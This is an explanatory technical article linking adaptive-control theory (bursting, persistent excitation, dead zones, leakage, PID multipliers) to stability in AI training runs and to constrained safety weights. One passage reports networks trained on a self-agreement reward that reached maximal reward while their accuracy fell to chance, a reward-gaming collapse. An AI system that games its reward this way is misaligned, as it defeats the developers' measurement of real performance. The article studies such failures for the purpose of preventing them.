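Once the output is on target, it stays there for any $s$. Measurement noise moves the estimates up and down, and nothing in the steady data pushes $s$ back towards 1. The loop is stable only while $s$ is above one half, the same limit as for the bather in the shower. At $s=0.4$ each deviation is multiplied by −1.5 at every step, so an error of 0.01 passes 0.5 within ten steps.

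The oscillation then provides the missing information. With a target of 2 and $s=0.4$, an output of 2.1 leads to an input of 0.8 and a next output of 1.85, not the 2 that the estimates predicted. Without noise, that step and the resting point determine $b$ and $c$ exactly, but the tuner needs larger swings if there is noise. The estimates return to roughly their true values, the loop settles, and the drift starts again. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) pointed out that feedback systems with fixed settings show no such slow instability.

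Bursting can occur without noise. In *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, Åström used the plant $y_{t+1}=\theta_0y_t+a+u_t$ with a tuner whose model omits the constant push $a$. The tuner can only adjust its estimate of $\theta_0$, so the estimate absorbs the push and has its resting point at $\theta_0+a/y_0$, where $y_0$ is the target. At that point the output equals the target, but small deviations are multiplied by about $-a/y_0$ at each step. With a target of 1 and an adaptation rate of 0.1, the resting point becomes unstable when $a$ exceeds about 0.95. The output then oscillates more and more widely until the push is small by comparison, the estimate moves back towards $\theta_0$, and the oscillation dies down.

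Åström also considered noise in the gains. In his simplest model, the average deviation dies out at the same speed whatever the noise. But the variance is proportional to $1/(2-r)$, where $r$ is the strength of the noise in the gain, so it becomes infinite when $r$ reaches 2. Such a system looks calm most of the time but makes rare, very large excursions. Espana and Praly (1993) connect intermittent bursts with chaos, where a tiny difference at the start grows into a large one, so the time of the next burst may be hard to predict.

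### Persistent excitation

The drift in Anderson's example cannot build up if the data keep revealing both unknowns. Mejia Uzeda and Broucke (2025), in *On Regular Regressors in Adaptive Control*, state the condition, called *persistent excitation*, as

$$\frac1T\int_t^{t+T} w(\tau)\,w(\tau)^{\mathsf T}\,d\tau \;\succeq\; \beta I \quad\text{for all } t.$$

Here $w$ lists the signals that multiply the unknown numbers, and $T$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Over every stretch of time of length $T$, the signals must vary by at least a fixed amount, enough to expose an error in any combination of the unknowns.

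In the steady example, $w = (-y, u)$ is always $(-2,1)$. If the estimate of $c$ is too high by 1 and the estimate of $b$ is too high by 2, the errors add −2 and +2 to the prediction, so they always cancel. The condition fails only in this direction, and the estimates drift along it.

The words "for all $t$" also matter. Mejia Uzeda and Broucke describe a signal that switches on and off, with each period twice as long as the one before. In the long run it has been on for between a third and two thirds of the elapsed time, yet it is not persistently exciting, because its off periods eventually become longer than any fixed $T$.

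### Five remedies

Noise causes drift most directly in the rule $\dot k=\gamma x^2$ from the scalar Lyapunov proof. A real controller uses the measurement $z=x+n$ in place of $x$, where $n$ is noise. The average of $z^2$ stays above zero even when $x$ is zero, so the gain never stops rising. With $\gamma=1$ and noise of typical size 0.1, it rises by 0.01 per second. At that rate, the gain in the earlier example with two small lags would go from its resting value of 20 to the stability limit of 162 in about four hours.

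| Remedy | Formula | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | $\dot k=\gamma z^2$ if $z^2>\delta^2$, otherwise 0 | The designer must know how large the noise can get, and errors up to about $\delta$ remain |
| Leakage, or σ-modification | $\dot k=\gamma z^2-\sigma k$ | The gain leaks away even when it is right |
| Projection | $\dot k=\gamma z^2$ while $k<k_{\max}$, otherwise 0 | The designer must know a limit that admits a good gain and excludes every bad one |
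| Switching off | $\dot k=\gamma z^2$ while the data are informative, otherwise 0 | The tuner misses changes in the plant while it is off |
| Probing | $u=\bar u+A\,w$, with $w$ a varied test signal of amplitude $A$ | The test signal disturbs the plant |

Probing is for tuners that estimate the plant. In the rule $\dot k=\gamma z^2$ it would only make the gain climb faster.

Leakage can itself cause bursts. With the unstable plant $\dot x=10x+u$, $\gamma=1$, no noise and a leak of 1% per second, the gain first jumps to about 20 and the deviation vanishes. The gain then leaks for more than two minutes. It falls below 10, where it is too small to stabilize the plant, and reaches about 4 before the deviation is large enough to notice again. The deviation peaks near 6 and drives the gain back up. With a little noise, the burst comes sooner and is smaller. *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning*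 (2025) cites a paper on bursting under the σ-modification.

The leak $-\sigma(k-k_0)$, which pulls the gain towards a value $k_0$ known to stabilise the plant, avoids this problem. *MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023) uses a similar pull in a method that estimates a plant's state and its unknown parameters together from recent data. In its example, the input is uninformative most of the time. The standard method's parameter estimate drifts during those periods, and the state estimate goes wrong whenever the input becomes informative again. The paper remedies this by pulling the parameter towards a fixed first guess instead of the latest estimate.

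Projection works well when the designer knows the plant roughly. In Anderson's example, suppose the true $b$ lies between 0.8 and 1.5. If the tuner never lets $\hat b$ fall below 0.8, then $s$ is at least 0.53, and drift along the line of equal ratios cannot reach the unstable region. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, the same precaution would fail.

*Exponentially Stable Adaptive Control Under Semi-PE Condition* (2022) notes that the first three remedies (dead zones, projection and leakage) keep the settings bounded under disturbances but do not guarantee that the settings converge exponentially to the right values without persistent excitation.

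### When to stop adapting

Tore Hägglund, in *Lessons Learned during 50 Years in Control* (2026), recalls that enthusiasts saw an early industrial adaptive controller as the end of control research. But the controller was hard to start up, and ordinary disturbances misled it. His first rule is to adapt only during excitation. To detect excitation, he filters slow changes out of the plant's input and output and waits until the filtered output is large.

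Large movements can still mislead the tuner. Input and output move in the same direction when an operator changes the target, but in opposite directions when the controller pushes against a disturbance, such as a rush of cold water into a heater. A tuner that treated the second case like the first would learn the wrong gain, so Hägglund stops adaptation when the disturbance dominates.

Hägglund also stops adaptation when the loop oscillates. His detector adds up the absolute error between successive zero crossings, and a run of large totals signals an oscillation. He stops adaptation because many industrial oscillations come from sticking valves, which the tuner's model leaves out. He cites a paper-mill audit in which about 30% of all loops had sticking or slack valves. A tuner that learned from those oscillations would detune a controller that had nothing wrong with it. In Anderson's example,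 however, the oscillation is what corrects the estimates, so stopping adaptation gives up the system's ability to recover from a burst by itself. That is acceptable if a person or a backup controller can step in.

Probing has the opposite problem, since it keeps disturbing a plant that the tuner may already know well. Earlier schemes reduced the probing as the prediction error fell. But a small prediction error does not show that the estimates are right, as Anderson's steady plant demonstrates, so these schemes never let the probing stop altogether. Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence*, tie its amplitude to the estimator's own measure of its remaining uncertainty:

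$$A_t = A_0\left(\frac{p_t}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad 0<\beta<1.$$

Here $p_t$ is the largest eigenvalue of the estimator's covariance matrix, which measures the uncertainty in the least-known direction. Because $\beta$ is below 1, the probing fades more slowly than the uncertainty. Oveissi and Goel prove that both go to zero while the estimates converge to the true values. They tested the scheme on a plant with six unknowns. Each sine wave in the input can reveal two unknowns, so the plant needed three, but its normal input had only two. The estimates converged with either constant or fading probing, but never converged without probing.

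Fading probing reduces uncertainty more slowly than constant probing. By a rough calculation, making the uncertainty ten times smaller takes ten times as many steps with constant probing, and about 400 times as many with fading probing at $\beta=0.8$. The proof also assumes a stable plant that never changes and measurements without noise. Since $p_t$ can only fall, the probing never resumes if the plant changes later. The scheme is therefore a poor fit for a training run, where the plant is supposed to change.

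### Training runs that improve and then collapse

Some of the clearest evidence of delayed failure in AI training comes from GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which a model learns from answers generated by an older copy of itself, refreshed every $S$ updates. On language models with one and three billion parameters, the largest stable learning rate $\eta$ was roughly proportional to $1/S$, so doubling $S$ roughly halved it.

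Above that limit, runs could improve for a long time before the reward fell abruptly. The number of updates before the collapse was roughly proportional to $1/\eta$. Halving the learning rate therefore roughly doubles the time before collapse, but doesn't prevent it if the new rate is still above the limit. Smaller disturbances in the Rohrs runs similarly delayed the failure without preventing it.

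Song and colleagues explain the timing with a model in which stale data reinforce the direction of recent movement. The weights then drift at a steady speed until they leave the region where the training objective is reliable. In the same theory, a run without such a drift lasts at least on the order of $1/\eta^2$ updates, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, because random steps mostly cancel. A developer could therefore diagnose a collapse by repeating the run at half the learning rate. If the second run lasts twice as long, drift is the likely cause, and if it lasts four times as long or more, random wandering is more plausible. The model assumes, without deriving it, that the drift keeps its direction each time the copy is refreshed.

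A late collapse can happen without stale data. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They made exactly one update per batch of fresh answers, so the probability ratio that PPO clips was always 1 and the clip never acted. The reward rose and then collapsed. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 did not prevent this, and the reward crashed to zero around step 900.

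They suggest that the penalty limits the model's average movement but not the most damaging individual updates. Changing the probability $p$ of an answer by a small amount $\delta$ moves the whole distribution by a KL divergence of at least about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

The same small change counts for about 13 times as much at $p=0.98$ as at $p=0.5$. The paper's method skips any answer whose typical word, or token, has a probability above about 0.86, and training stayed stable. Training collapsed within 100 steps when the same proportion of answers was skipped at random, which shows that it matters which answers are skipped, not just how many.

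A simpler explanation for the failed penalty is that it was too weak. A KL penalty acts like a leak towards a fixed reference model. If a drift pushes a setting at speed $v$ and a leak of strength $\sigma$ pulls it back, the setting comes to rest at a distance $v/\sigma$ from the reference. If the leak is too weak, the setting crosses the stability limit before it reaches that resting point. Zhang, Kim and colleagues tested only one coefficient in this experiment and acknowledge that a larger one might have delayed or prevented the crash. In a related setup without clipping, a strong enough KL penalty did stabilise training.

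### Is it bursting?

These collapses begin like bursting, with a long drift that the main measurement does not reveal. In Anderson's example, the tuner's estimates drift while the plant stays the same. In the GRPO runs, however, the model's weights, which are part of the plant, drifted while the learning rate and KL coefficient stayed constant. The failure did not require a self-tuning loop, although a badly designed one could add to it.

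A burst recovers because its oscillation supplies information, but collapse in GRPO removes the excitation that recovery would need. When the model fails every puzzle, all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, so the reward gives no direction for improvement. Only a KL penalty, if there is one, still pulls the model back. The slow instability that Kokotovic and colleagues described is therefore a better comparison than bursting.

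One kind of collapse does closely resemble Anderson's unidentifiable ratio. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), networks trained without correct labels and earned reward for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. In the runs that collapsed, the reward reached its maximum while accuracy fell to chance, because the network gave the same answer to every input. Agreeing on wrong answers earns the same reward as agreeing on right ones, just as different values of $b$ and $c$ give the same output. For one of the two network types, collapse became more likely as the training set grew. More data of the same kind did not help because the reward still measured only agreement.

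### Warnings and thresholds

If a collapsed model cannot recover by itself, the developer has to act before the collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that an agent's behaviour changed about 15 steps before its reward fell. The clearest sign was the number of turns the agent took per task, and the paper suggests an alarm when that number rises to 1.5 times its usual level. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied agents that earned extra reward for accurate predictions. A warning rule calibrated on four collapsed runs detected the collapse of three others 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. Removing the extra reward saved the run only when it was done early.

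Lead times differed widely across the few collapses observed, so 15 steps can't be treated as a general figure. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which a model's outputs become less varied while its validation scores hold steady or improve, and recovery gets harder as this continues. *What Broke & Why* sensibly recommends saving a copy of the model as soon as the alarm sounds, but that copy may already have drifted too far, so regular copies from before the alarm are safer.

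Shi, Kang and Zhu (2026), in *Let Credit Follow Computation*, built a controller that responds to warnings automatically while a language model trains on mathematics problems. It watches the KL divergence, the size of the gradient, how often clipping acts, the entropy of the outputs and the accuracy on 500 held-out problems, among other signals. It smooths the noisier ones with a moving average and picks one of four phases:

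| Phase | KL coefficient | Clip range | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.0020 | 0.20 | $10\times10^{-7}$ |
| Warning | 0.0035 | 0.16 | $7\times10^{-7}$ |
| Strong | 0.0045 | 0.14 | $5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Hard-stop | 0.0070 | 0.09 | $2\times10^{-7}$ |

A fall in accuracy of 4 percentage points from its best value calls for the warning phase, 8 points for the strong phase and 20 for the hard-stop. The controller tightens after two consecutive steps that call for a stricter phase, but loosens only after five clear steps. This built-in resistance to reversing, called *hysteresis*, keeps the settings from switching back and forth when a signal stays near a threshold.

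Smoothing and waiting both delay the controller's response. Suppose the KL divergence jumps from 0.05 to 0.15 and stays there, and each new reading counts for 0.4 of the moving average. The average then passes the warning threshold of 0.08 at the first step and the strong threshold of 0.12 at the third. With the two-step rule, the controller enters the warning phase at the second step and the strong phase at the fourth. That would be fast enough even for a collapse that gives 13 steps' notice, if one of the monitored signals changes that early.

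Most of the classical remedies have a counterpart here. The range below the warning thresholds works as a dead zone, because the controller ignores small movements within it. The four fixed phases act as a projection, since they keep the learning rate between $2\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ whatever the measurements. The KL penalty is a leak that gets stronger in each phase. Switching off has no real counterpart, because even the hard-stop phase keeps training at a fifth of the normal learning rate.

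If Song and colleagues are right about drift, cutting the learning rate to a fifth only makes the remaining time before collapse five times as long, unless the cut brings the run below the stability limit. Loosening after five clear steps is also risky, because the signals can calm down without the weights moving back, and the run could then resume its drift from where it stopped. A developer could guard against this by also tracking the sum of all learning rates used so far, which in Song's experiments predicted the collapse better than the number of steps did.

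There is no evidence yet on how much the controller helps. Shi and colleagues used it in all the runs of their main comparison, so any difference between those runs must come from something else. They turned it off for their separate stress tests, in which their training method was stable in 10 of 12 runs, compared with 3 of 12 for ordinary PPO.

### Probing a model in training

Most of all, the controller lacks probing. All its signals come from routine training data, except for those from 500 held-out problems that never change. Like a constant command to an aircraft, a fixed test can give the same reading for very different underlying states.

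In the same project, a developer who tracked only the fixed test of 500 problems would have missed lower scores on other benchmarks. Plain GRPO raised accuracy on the 500 problems from 42.4% to 53.8%, but the average on seven other benchmarks fell slightly, from 58.2% to 57.5%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy dropped from 47.0% to 40.4%. Each figure comes from a single trained model, and GPQA has only 198 questions, so part of that drop may be chance.

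For a model in training, probing therefore means regularly testing it on things that training does not cover, such as other subjects, unusual wording, or requests it should refuse. It can also mean briefly changing a training setting in a copy of the run to check that the model still responds as the tuner predicts. Tests on a saved copy use computing time but, unlike a test signal in a paper mill, do not disturb the run.

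To satisfy the condition for persistent excitation, the intervals between tests should have a fixed upper limit, because a schedule that doubles the gap after every success will eventually leave enough time for any drift to build up between tests. The tests also have to cover every direction in which a change would matter. This is impossible for a large model, because 500 scores can reveal small changes in at most 500 independent directions, and the model may have billions of weights. Developers therefore have to choose which changes they most need to detect. If a tuner uses the test results, they also need a second set of tests that it cannot access. Shi and colleagues withheld their seven benchmarks from the controller for that reason.

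## Adjusting the weights between goals

Most of the tuners described so far change how fast a model learns or how far training may move it. A tuner can also change what the model learns to do by adjusting the weights on its goals during training. People usually fix the rule for these adjustments before training starts, so the goals remain theirs, unlike in a system that chooses its own goals. But a fixed rule can still make a weight oscillate or let the weight on safety shrink to almost nothing.

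### A weight that rises while a limit is broken

Suppose a developer wants a model to be as helpful as possible while at most 1% of its answers are harmful. With a fixed weight on harmlessness, the developer has to guess which value will produce 1%. *Constrained training* looks for the weight during the run. It subtracts $\lambda$ times the harm rate from the reward, and after each update it changes $\lambda$ by the rule

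$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_t + \eta\,(c_t - d)\big),$$

where $c_t$ is the measured harm rate, $d$ the limit and $\eta$ the step size. The weight $\lambda$, a *Lagrange multiplier*, rises while the model breaks the limit and falls while the model stays within it.

Apart from the floor at zero, $\lambda$ is a running total of past violations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that this makes the rule an integral controller, and such controllers react late. When the harm rate oscillates around the limit, $\lambda$ lags a quarter of a cycle behind the violation. For example, if the limit is 1% and the harm rate falls to it from 3%, $\lambda$ rises throughout the fall and peaks just as the model meets the limit. The model then becomes more cautious than necessary, and the harm rate drops below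 1%. $\lambda$ falls until the harm rate is back at 1%, and by then it is too low.

The smallest example is a game in which one player chooses $x$ to minimise $\lambda x$ and the other chooses $\lambda$ to maximise it. Here $x$ plays the part of the violation, and the solution is $x=\lambda=0$. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.1\,\lambda_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + 0.1\,x_t.$$

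Squaring and adding these gives $x_{t+1}^2+\lambda_{t+1}^2 = 1.01\,(x_t^2+\lambda_t^2)$. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1.01}$, so after 1,000 steps the distance is about 145 times as large. A smaller step size slows this growth but does not stop it.

### Damping the oscillation

If the players move in turn, so that $x$ responds to the new $\lambda$, the distance stops growing, but it doesn't shrink either. To get it to shrink, the rule has to anticipate. An *optimistic* method replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, which assumes that the gradient will change again by as much as it just did. A proportional term lets the multiplier follow the present violation too:

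$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \kappa_i\,x_t + \kappa_p\,(x_t - x_{t-1}).$$

For very small steps, the game with this rule becomes $\ddot x + \kappa_p\,\dot x + \kappa_i\,x = 0$, the equation of a mass on a spring. The integral gain $\kappa_i$ is the spring's stiffness and $\kappa_p$ is the friction. Without a proportional term there is no friction, so the mass oscillates forever.

| Updates, with steps of 0.1 | Factor per step | Distance after 1,000 steps |
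|---|---|---|
| Both players at once | 1.005 | 145 times larger |
| In turn | 1 | About the same |
| Both at once, optimistic | 0.995 | 160 times smaller |
| In turn, with $\kappa_p=1$ | 0.949 | About $10^{-23}$ of the start |
| In turn, with momentum of 0.9 on $\lambda$ | 1.076 | Over $10^{31}$ times larger |

Developers can easily make the mistake in the last row, because momentum speeds up ordinary training and 0.9 is a common setting. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) proves that positive momentum of the usual kind is equivalent to a negative $\kappa_p$, or friction with the wrong sign. It also shows that optimistic updates of the multiplier are the special case $\kappa_p=\kappa_i$.

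A derivative term helps less here. It adds mass in the spring equation, so on its own it slows the oscillation without damping it.

The game is a worst case because its objective has no curvature. In real training, the curvature of the loss damps the oscillation somewhat, but often too little. Sohrabi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on two kinds of iris, with one constraint for each training example. Only their proportional-integral rule brought the multipliers to their correct values. Every method that did not diverge still classified all the flowers correctly, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the oscillation.

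Proportional terms also amplify noise. In a second experiment, Sohrabi and colleagues required a classifier to give positive predictions at the same rate in ten demographic groups. The multipliers were unsteady until the proportional term used a heavily smoothed measure of the violation. With smoothing, the rule reduced the largest violation from 20% to about 1.7%. Plain integral control achieved the same reduction, but more slowly and with lower training accuracy.

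The benefit was clearer for an image classifier that could keep at most 30% of the channels in each layer. Under integral control, the weight on this constraint grew too large, and the layers ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit. With a proportional term, the layers ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it. Test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2% because the network kept more of its capacity.

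### Multipliers for simulated robots

Stooke and colleagues applied the full proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule to reinforcement learning. They tested it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals and incur a cost for touching hazards. With the ordinary multiplier, costs oscillated or overshot the limit in most of the environments. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept rewards high. It also reduced the total violation during training for a wide range of integral gains in all four environments they compared. Total violation is a better test of a safety rule than the final score because it includes the harm done while the system learns.

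Raising the integral gain to 0.1 also removed the oscillation, but the weight then jumped between its extremes and the robots learned less. Earlier convergence proofs, by contrast, required the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which is the model being trained. Stooke and colleagues observed that such a slow multiplier may allow many violations before the penalty takes full effect. Safety therefore calls for a faster multiplier than those proofs allow.

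The right gains also depend on units. When Stooke and colleagues multiplied all rewards by ten, the controller behaved as if they had divided its gains by ten. They fixed this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Normalisation similarly made hypergradient descent independent of the size of the loss.

*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method, reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after much tuning. In its driving task, the PID rule had a lower average cost than ordinary multipliers (13.7 against 16.7), but the worst 1% of its episodes had costs above 83, against 64 for ordinary multipliers. A multiplier controls the average cost, so even a well-damped one can leave rare episodes with very high costs.

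### A convergence proof for language models

Over a full circle, the average position in the game lies close to the solution, and many older guarantees concern only such averages. But developers release the last version of a model, not the average of all versions in the run. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) therefore study the last version of a language model that maximises a weighted sum of rewards, minus a KL penalty, while keeping other rewards above set thresholds. They prove that with optimistic updates of both the model and the multipliers, the distance from the latest version to the best permitted model shrinks by a constant factor per step.

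The proof assumes that some model meets all the thresholds at once with room to spare. If two safety requirements contradict each other, no such model exists and the multipliers can grow without limit. The proof also requires bounded rewards and a reference model that gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability. A language model formally meets the last condition, but for answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that minimum can't be higher than about $10^{-470}$.

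That first result assumes that the probability of every answer can be set freely. For a network with weights, the proof needs further assumptions about how smoothly the probabilities depend on the weights and how accurate each update is, and it guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of this neighbourhood depends on the errors in the updates and on the minimum probability, so it may be too large to be useful for a real language model.

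Li and colleagues illustrate the method with one prompt and two answers. The first answer earns more reward, but the constraint caps its probability at 0.3, the same as under the reference model. The KL weight is 0.05 and both step sizes are 0.6. Ordinary updates fail to converge, but optimistic updates reach the solution.

In a linear approximation near the solution, the problem arises because simultaneous updates overcome the damping from the KL penalty when the multiplier's step size exceeds $0.05/(0.3\times0.7)$, or about 0.24. A smaller step would therefore also have worked, as would measuring the constraint on the model that had just been updated. The calculation suggests that developers who lower the KL weight should also reduce the multiplier's step size.

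The main experiment used a language model with seven billion parameters, one reward for helpfulness and one constraint on safety. Its algorithm differed from the one in the proof because the model learned with PPO's clipped updates and only the multiplier, stored as its logarithm, received the optimistic correction. Li and colleagues chose large step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable. At those settings, their method met the safety constraint, and the ordinary one did worse on both helpfulness and safety. The result shows a stabilising effect, but not whether the method would help developers who use normal step sizes.

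### The KL penalty as a multiplier

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for a KL penalty, which is that a model that maximises only a learned reward may exploit the errors in that reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that when the penalty's weight is zero, the objective no longer refers to the original model, so training can erase what the model had learned before.

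When a controller adjusts $\beta$ to reach a target divergence, as Ziegler's did, $\beta$ acts as a multiplier for the constraint that the divergence equal the target. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converters, uses a common form of the rule:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,\exp\!\big(\alpha\,(\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}})\big),$$

with a lower and an upper limit on $\beta$. Engineers call this rule proportional, but because every update multiplies the previous $\beta$, the errors add up in its logarithm. For the model in training, the effect is that of an integral controller, with the same tendency to react late.

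Zhou used a PID version for *Pixelis*, the image-inspecting model, with a target of 0.15 and a permitted band from 0.10 to 0.20:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \text{clip}\Big(\beta_t\big[1 + 0.30\,e_t + 0.05\,I_t + 0.10\,(e_t - e_{t-1})\big],\ 10^{-3},\ 10^{2}\Big).$$

Here $e_t$ is the smoothed divergence minus the target, and $I_t$ is the running sum of these errors, which Zhou limits to between −5 and 5. Without that limit, a long period above the target would build up a sum that kept raising $\beta$ long after the divergence had come down, which engineers call *windup*. The derivative term stays off for the first 100 steps.

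The controller ran while the model kept learning from its own unlabelled answers. Over 8,000 updates, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.5%. The median divergence was about 0.16, and the 95th percentile was about 0.19. Without KL control, the divergence passed 0.40 and accuracy collapsed, so some control was necessary, but this result doesn't show whether PID works better than a well-chosen constant penalty. The range of divergence also depended on the quality of the training signal. On 5,000 queries from changed conditions, the 95th percentile reached 0.29 when the model learned from a plain majority vote among its answers.

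Other developers should be careful about copying these gains. Since $\beta$ already accumulates the proportional term, the integral term accumulates twice. In a simple linear model, such a loop oscillates if the measurement lags by more than about $0.30/0.05 = 6$ updates, or slightly more with the derivative term. Zhou's smoothing alone adds a lag of about nine updates. Zhou reports an overshoot of less than 10%, so the real loop evidently behaved better than the linear model predicts. Still, the gains may leave little margin for an AI model that responds more slowly.

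Some adaptive KL weights have no target distance. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adjusts the weight according to the sign of a reward derived from another trained model. The scale of that reward is unknown, so a constant weight would be hard to choose. But a rule that responds only to the reward does not directly limit how far the model moves.

### Weights that follow learning progress

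Some goals have no natural limit, and developers want more of each. The standard method is to maximize a weighted sum with constant weights, which can miss good compromises. Suppose three possible models score (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) on accuracy and brevity. None is worse than another on both goals, so all three lie on the *Pareto front*, the set of options where improving on one goal means losing on another. If the weights add up to 1, the middle model's weighted sum is always 0.4 and one of the other models always reaches at least 0.5, so no constant weights select the middle model.

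In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of changing rewards during training. The first multiplies the whole reward by a number between 0.5 and 2, which is higher when the latest model has extended the Pareto front, and doesn't change the proportions between the goals. This multiplier should have almost no effect in GRPO, because standard GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their spread, which cancels any common factor. Yet accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% in one of the GRPO comparisons. If the training code used the standard normalisation, that difference is mostly chance, and other differences of similar size may be too.

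Their second method does change the proportions. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of goal $i$, the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to improve it fastest. At each step, the rule computes

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,\exp\!\big(\tau\, g_i\cdot \textstyle\sum_k g_k\big)$$

and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The adaptation rate is $\tau$. A goal gains weight if its own gradient is large and if progress on it also helps the others.

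Lu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for accuracy, brevity and clarity. With GRPO, the gradient rule matched the accuracy of the best constant weighting, 83.6%, and cut the average answer from 831 tokens to 650. With REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.2%. With RLOO, answers got shorter and clearer, but one constant weighting was more accurate. The weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2 because the model quickly learned to be brief, and most of that weight moved to accuracy.

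To keep the rule mathematically valid, they left out the KL penalty and in effect turned off clipping. They found that training went better without clipping, but both the KL penalty and clipping normally help keep a run from drifting. Gains were small when goals really conflicted. In two other eight-billion-parameter models, Ministral and Llama 3.1, shorter answers were less accurate, and changing the weights could not remove that trade-off.

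The gradient rule is also expensive. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, measured training steps that took 2.6 to 2.9 times as long with it. Their own stage-aware weighting adds less than 3%. It looks only at how much each reward varies within a batch, relative to its mean:

$$w_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_l \text{CV}_l}, \qquad \text{CV}_k = \frac{\text{standard deviation of reward } k}{\text{mean of reward } k}.$$

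When all answers get nearly the same score on a goal, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and the rule moves weight to goals where the scores still differ.

He and colleagues tested the rule on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters that learned to call software tools. Under GRPO, using the rule instead of equal weights raised accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% for the smaller model and from 36.3% to 36.4% for the larger. Under a variant of GRPO that normalises each reward separately, the larger model improved from 35.6% to 36.6%. On a summarisation task, the total score rose from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20. Each figure is an average of four evaluations, so it does not show how much results vary between training runs. Every experiment had just two rewards, and none of them concerned safety.

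The tool experiment also shows a weakness of the signal. A reward may stop varying because the model has mastered the goal, or only because it has stopped improving. The reward for correct calls levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, so its weight fell, even though the finished models still got only about a third of the benchmark right.

### What keeps a safety weight above zero

| Rule | What moves the weight | Lowest weight | What the experiments tested |
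|---|---|---|---|
| PID multiplier (Stooke and colleagues) | Violation of a limit and its rate of change | 0 | Violations throughout training, over many gains |
| Optimistic log-multiplier (Li and colleagues) | Violation of a limit | Above 0, but possibly tiny | Reward and safety at one aggressive setting |
| PID on the KL penalty (Zhou) | Distance from a target | 0.001 | Whether the divergence stayed in its band |
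| Gradient rule (Lu and colleagues) | Agreement between gradients | Above 0, with no practical floor | Benchmark scores and training speed |
| Stage-aware weighting (He and colleagues) | Variation of a reward within a batch | 0 | Benchmark scores and computing cost |

A multiplier of zero is often correct. If a model stays below 1% harmful answers without a penalty, the constraint needs no weight. The weight rises again once the measured harm rate exceeds the limit. Without the floor at zero, a long period below the limit would make the multiplier negative, and the rule would first have to raise it back to zero.

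How quickly the weight returns depends on the design. If a log-multiplier has shrunk to 0.001 and each update adds 0.05 to its logarithm (0.5 times a violation of 0.1), it needs about 138 updates to get back to 1. Rules that multiply the old weight can't recover from exactly zero, so the floors in *PowerGenie* and *Pixelis* matter. *Forecast Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Electricity Load Scheduling* (2026) adds its PID correction to the KL weight, so the weight can recover from zero.

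A proportional term can also lower the weight too early. With $\kappa_i=0.1$ and $\kappa_p=1$, a violation that falls from 0.5 to 0.4 changes the weight by $0.04-0.10=-0.06$, although the model is still far over the limit. This early decrease helps prevent overshoot, but for a safety constraint a developer may prefer some overshoot, since it makes the model too cautious instead of too harmful.

The gradient rule doesn't use a limit, and it can lower the weight on safety because safety conflicts with another goal. Suppose the gradient for helpfulness is (3, 0) and the gradient for safety is (−1, 1). Their sum is (2, 1), so helpfulness scores 6 and safety scores −1. At $\tau=0.1$, the weight on safety roughly halves relative to the weight on helpfulness at every step. If the gradients stayed the same, helpfulness would have about 1,100 times the weight of safety after ten steps.

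Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between two weights stays bounded if the sum of the values of $\tau$ converges, so the tuner gradually stops adjusting the weights. But in this example, with a sum of 1, their bound allows a ratio of about $4\times10^{15}$. In their one test with a security goal, a model had to write database queries that were correct and resisted attacks. The gradient rule gave the best trade-offs, but the learning rate was constant, so the condition for the bound would not hold if training continued indefinitely.

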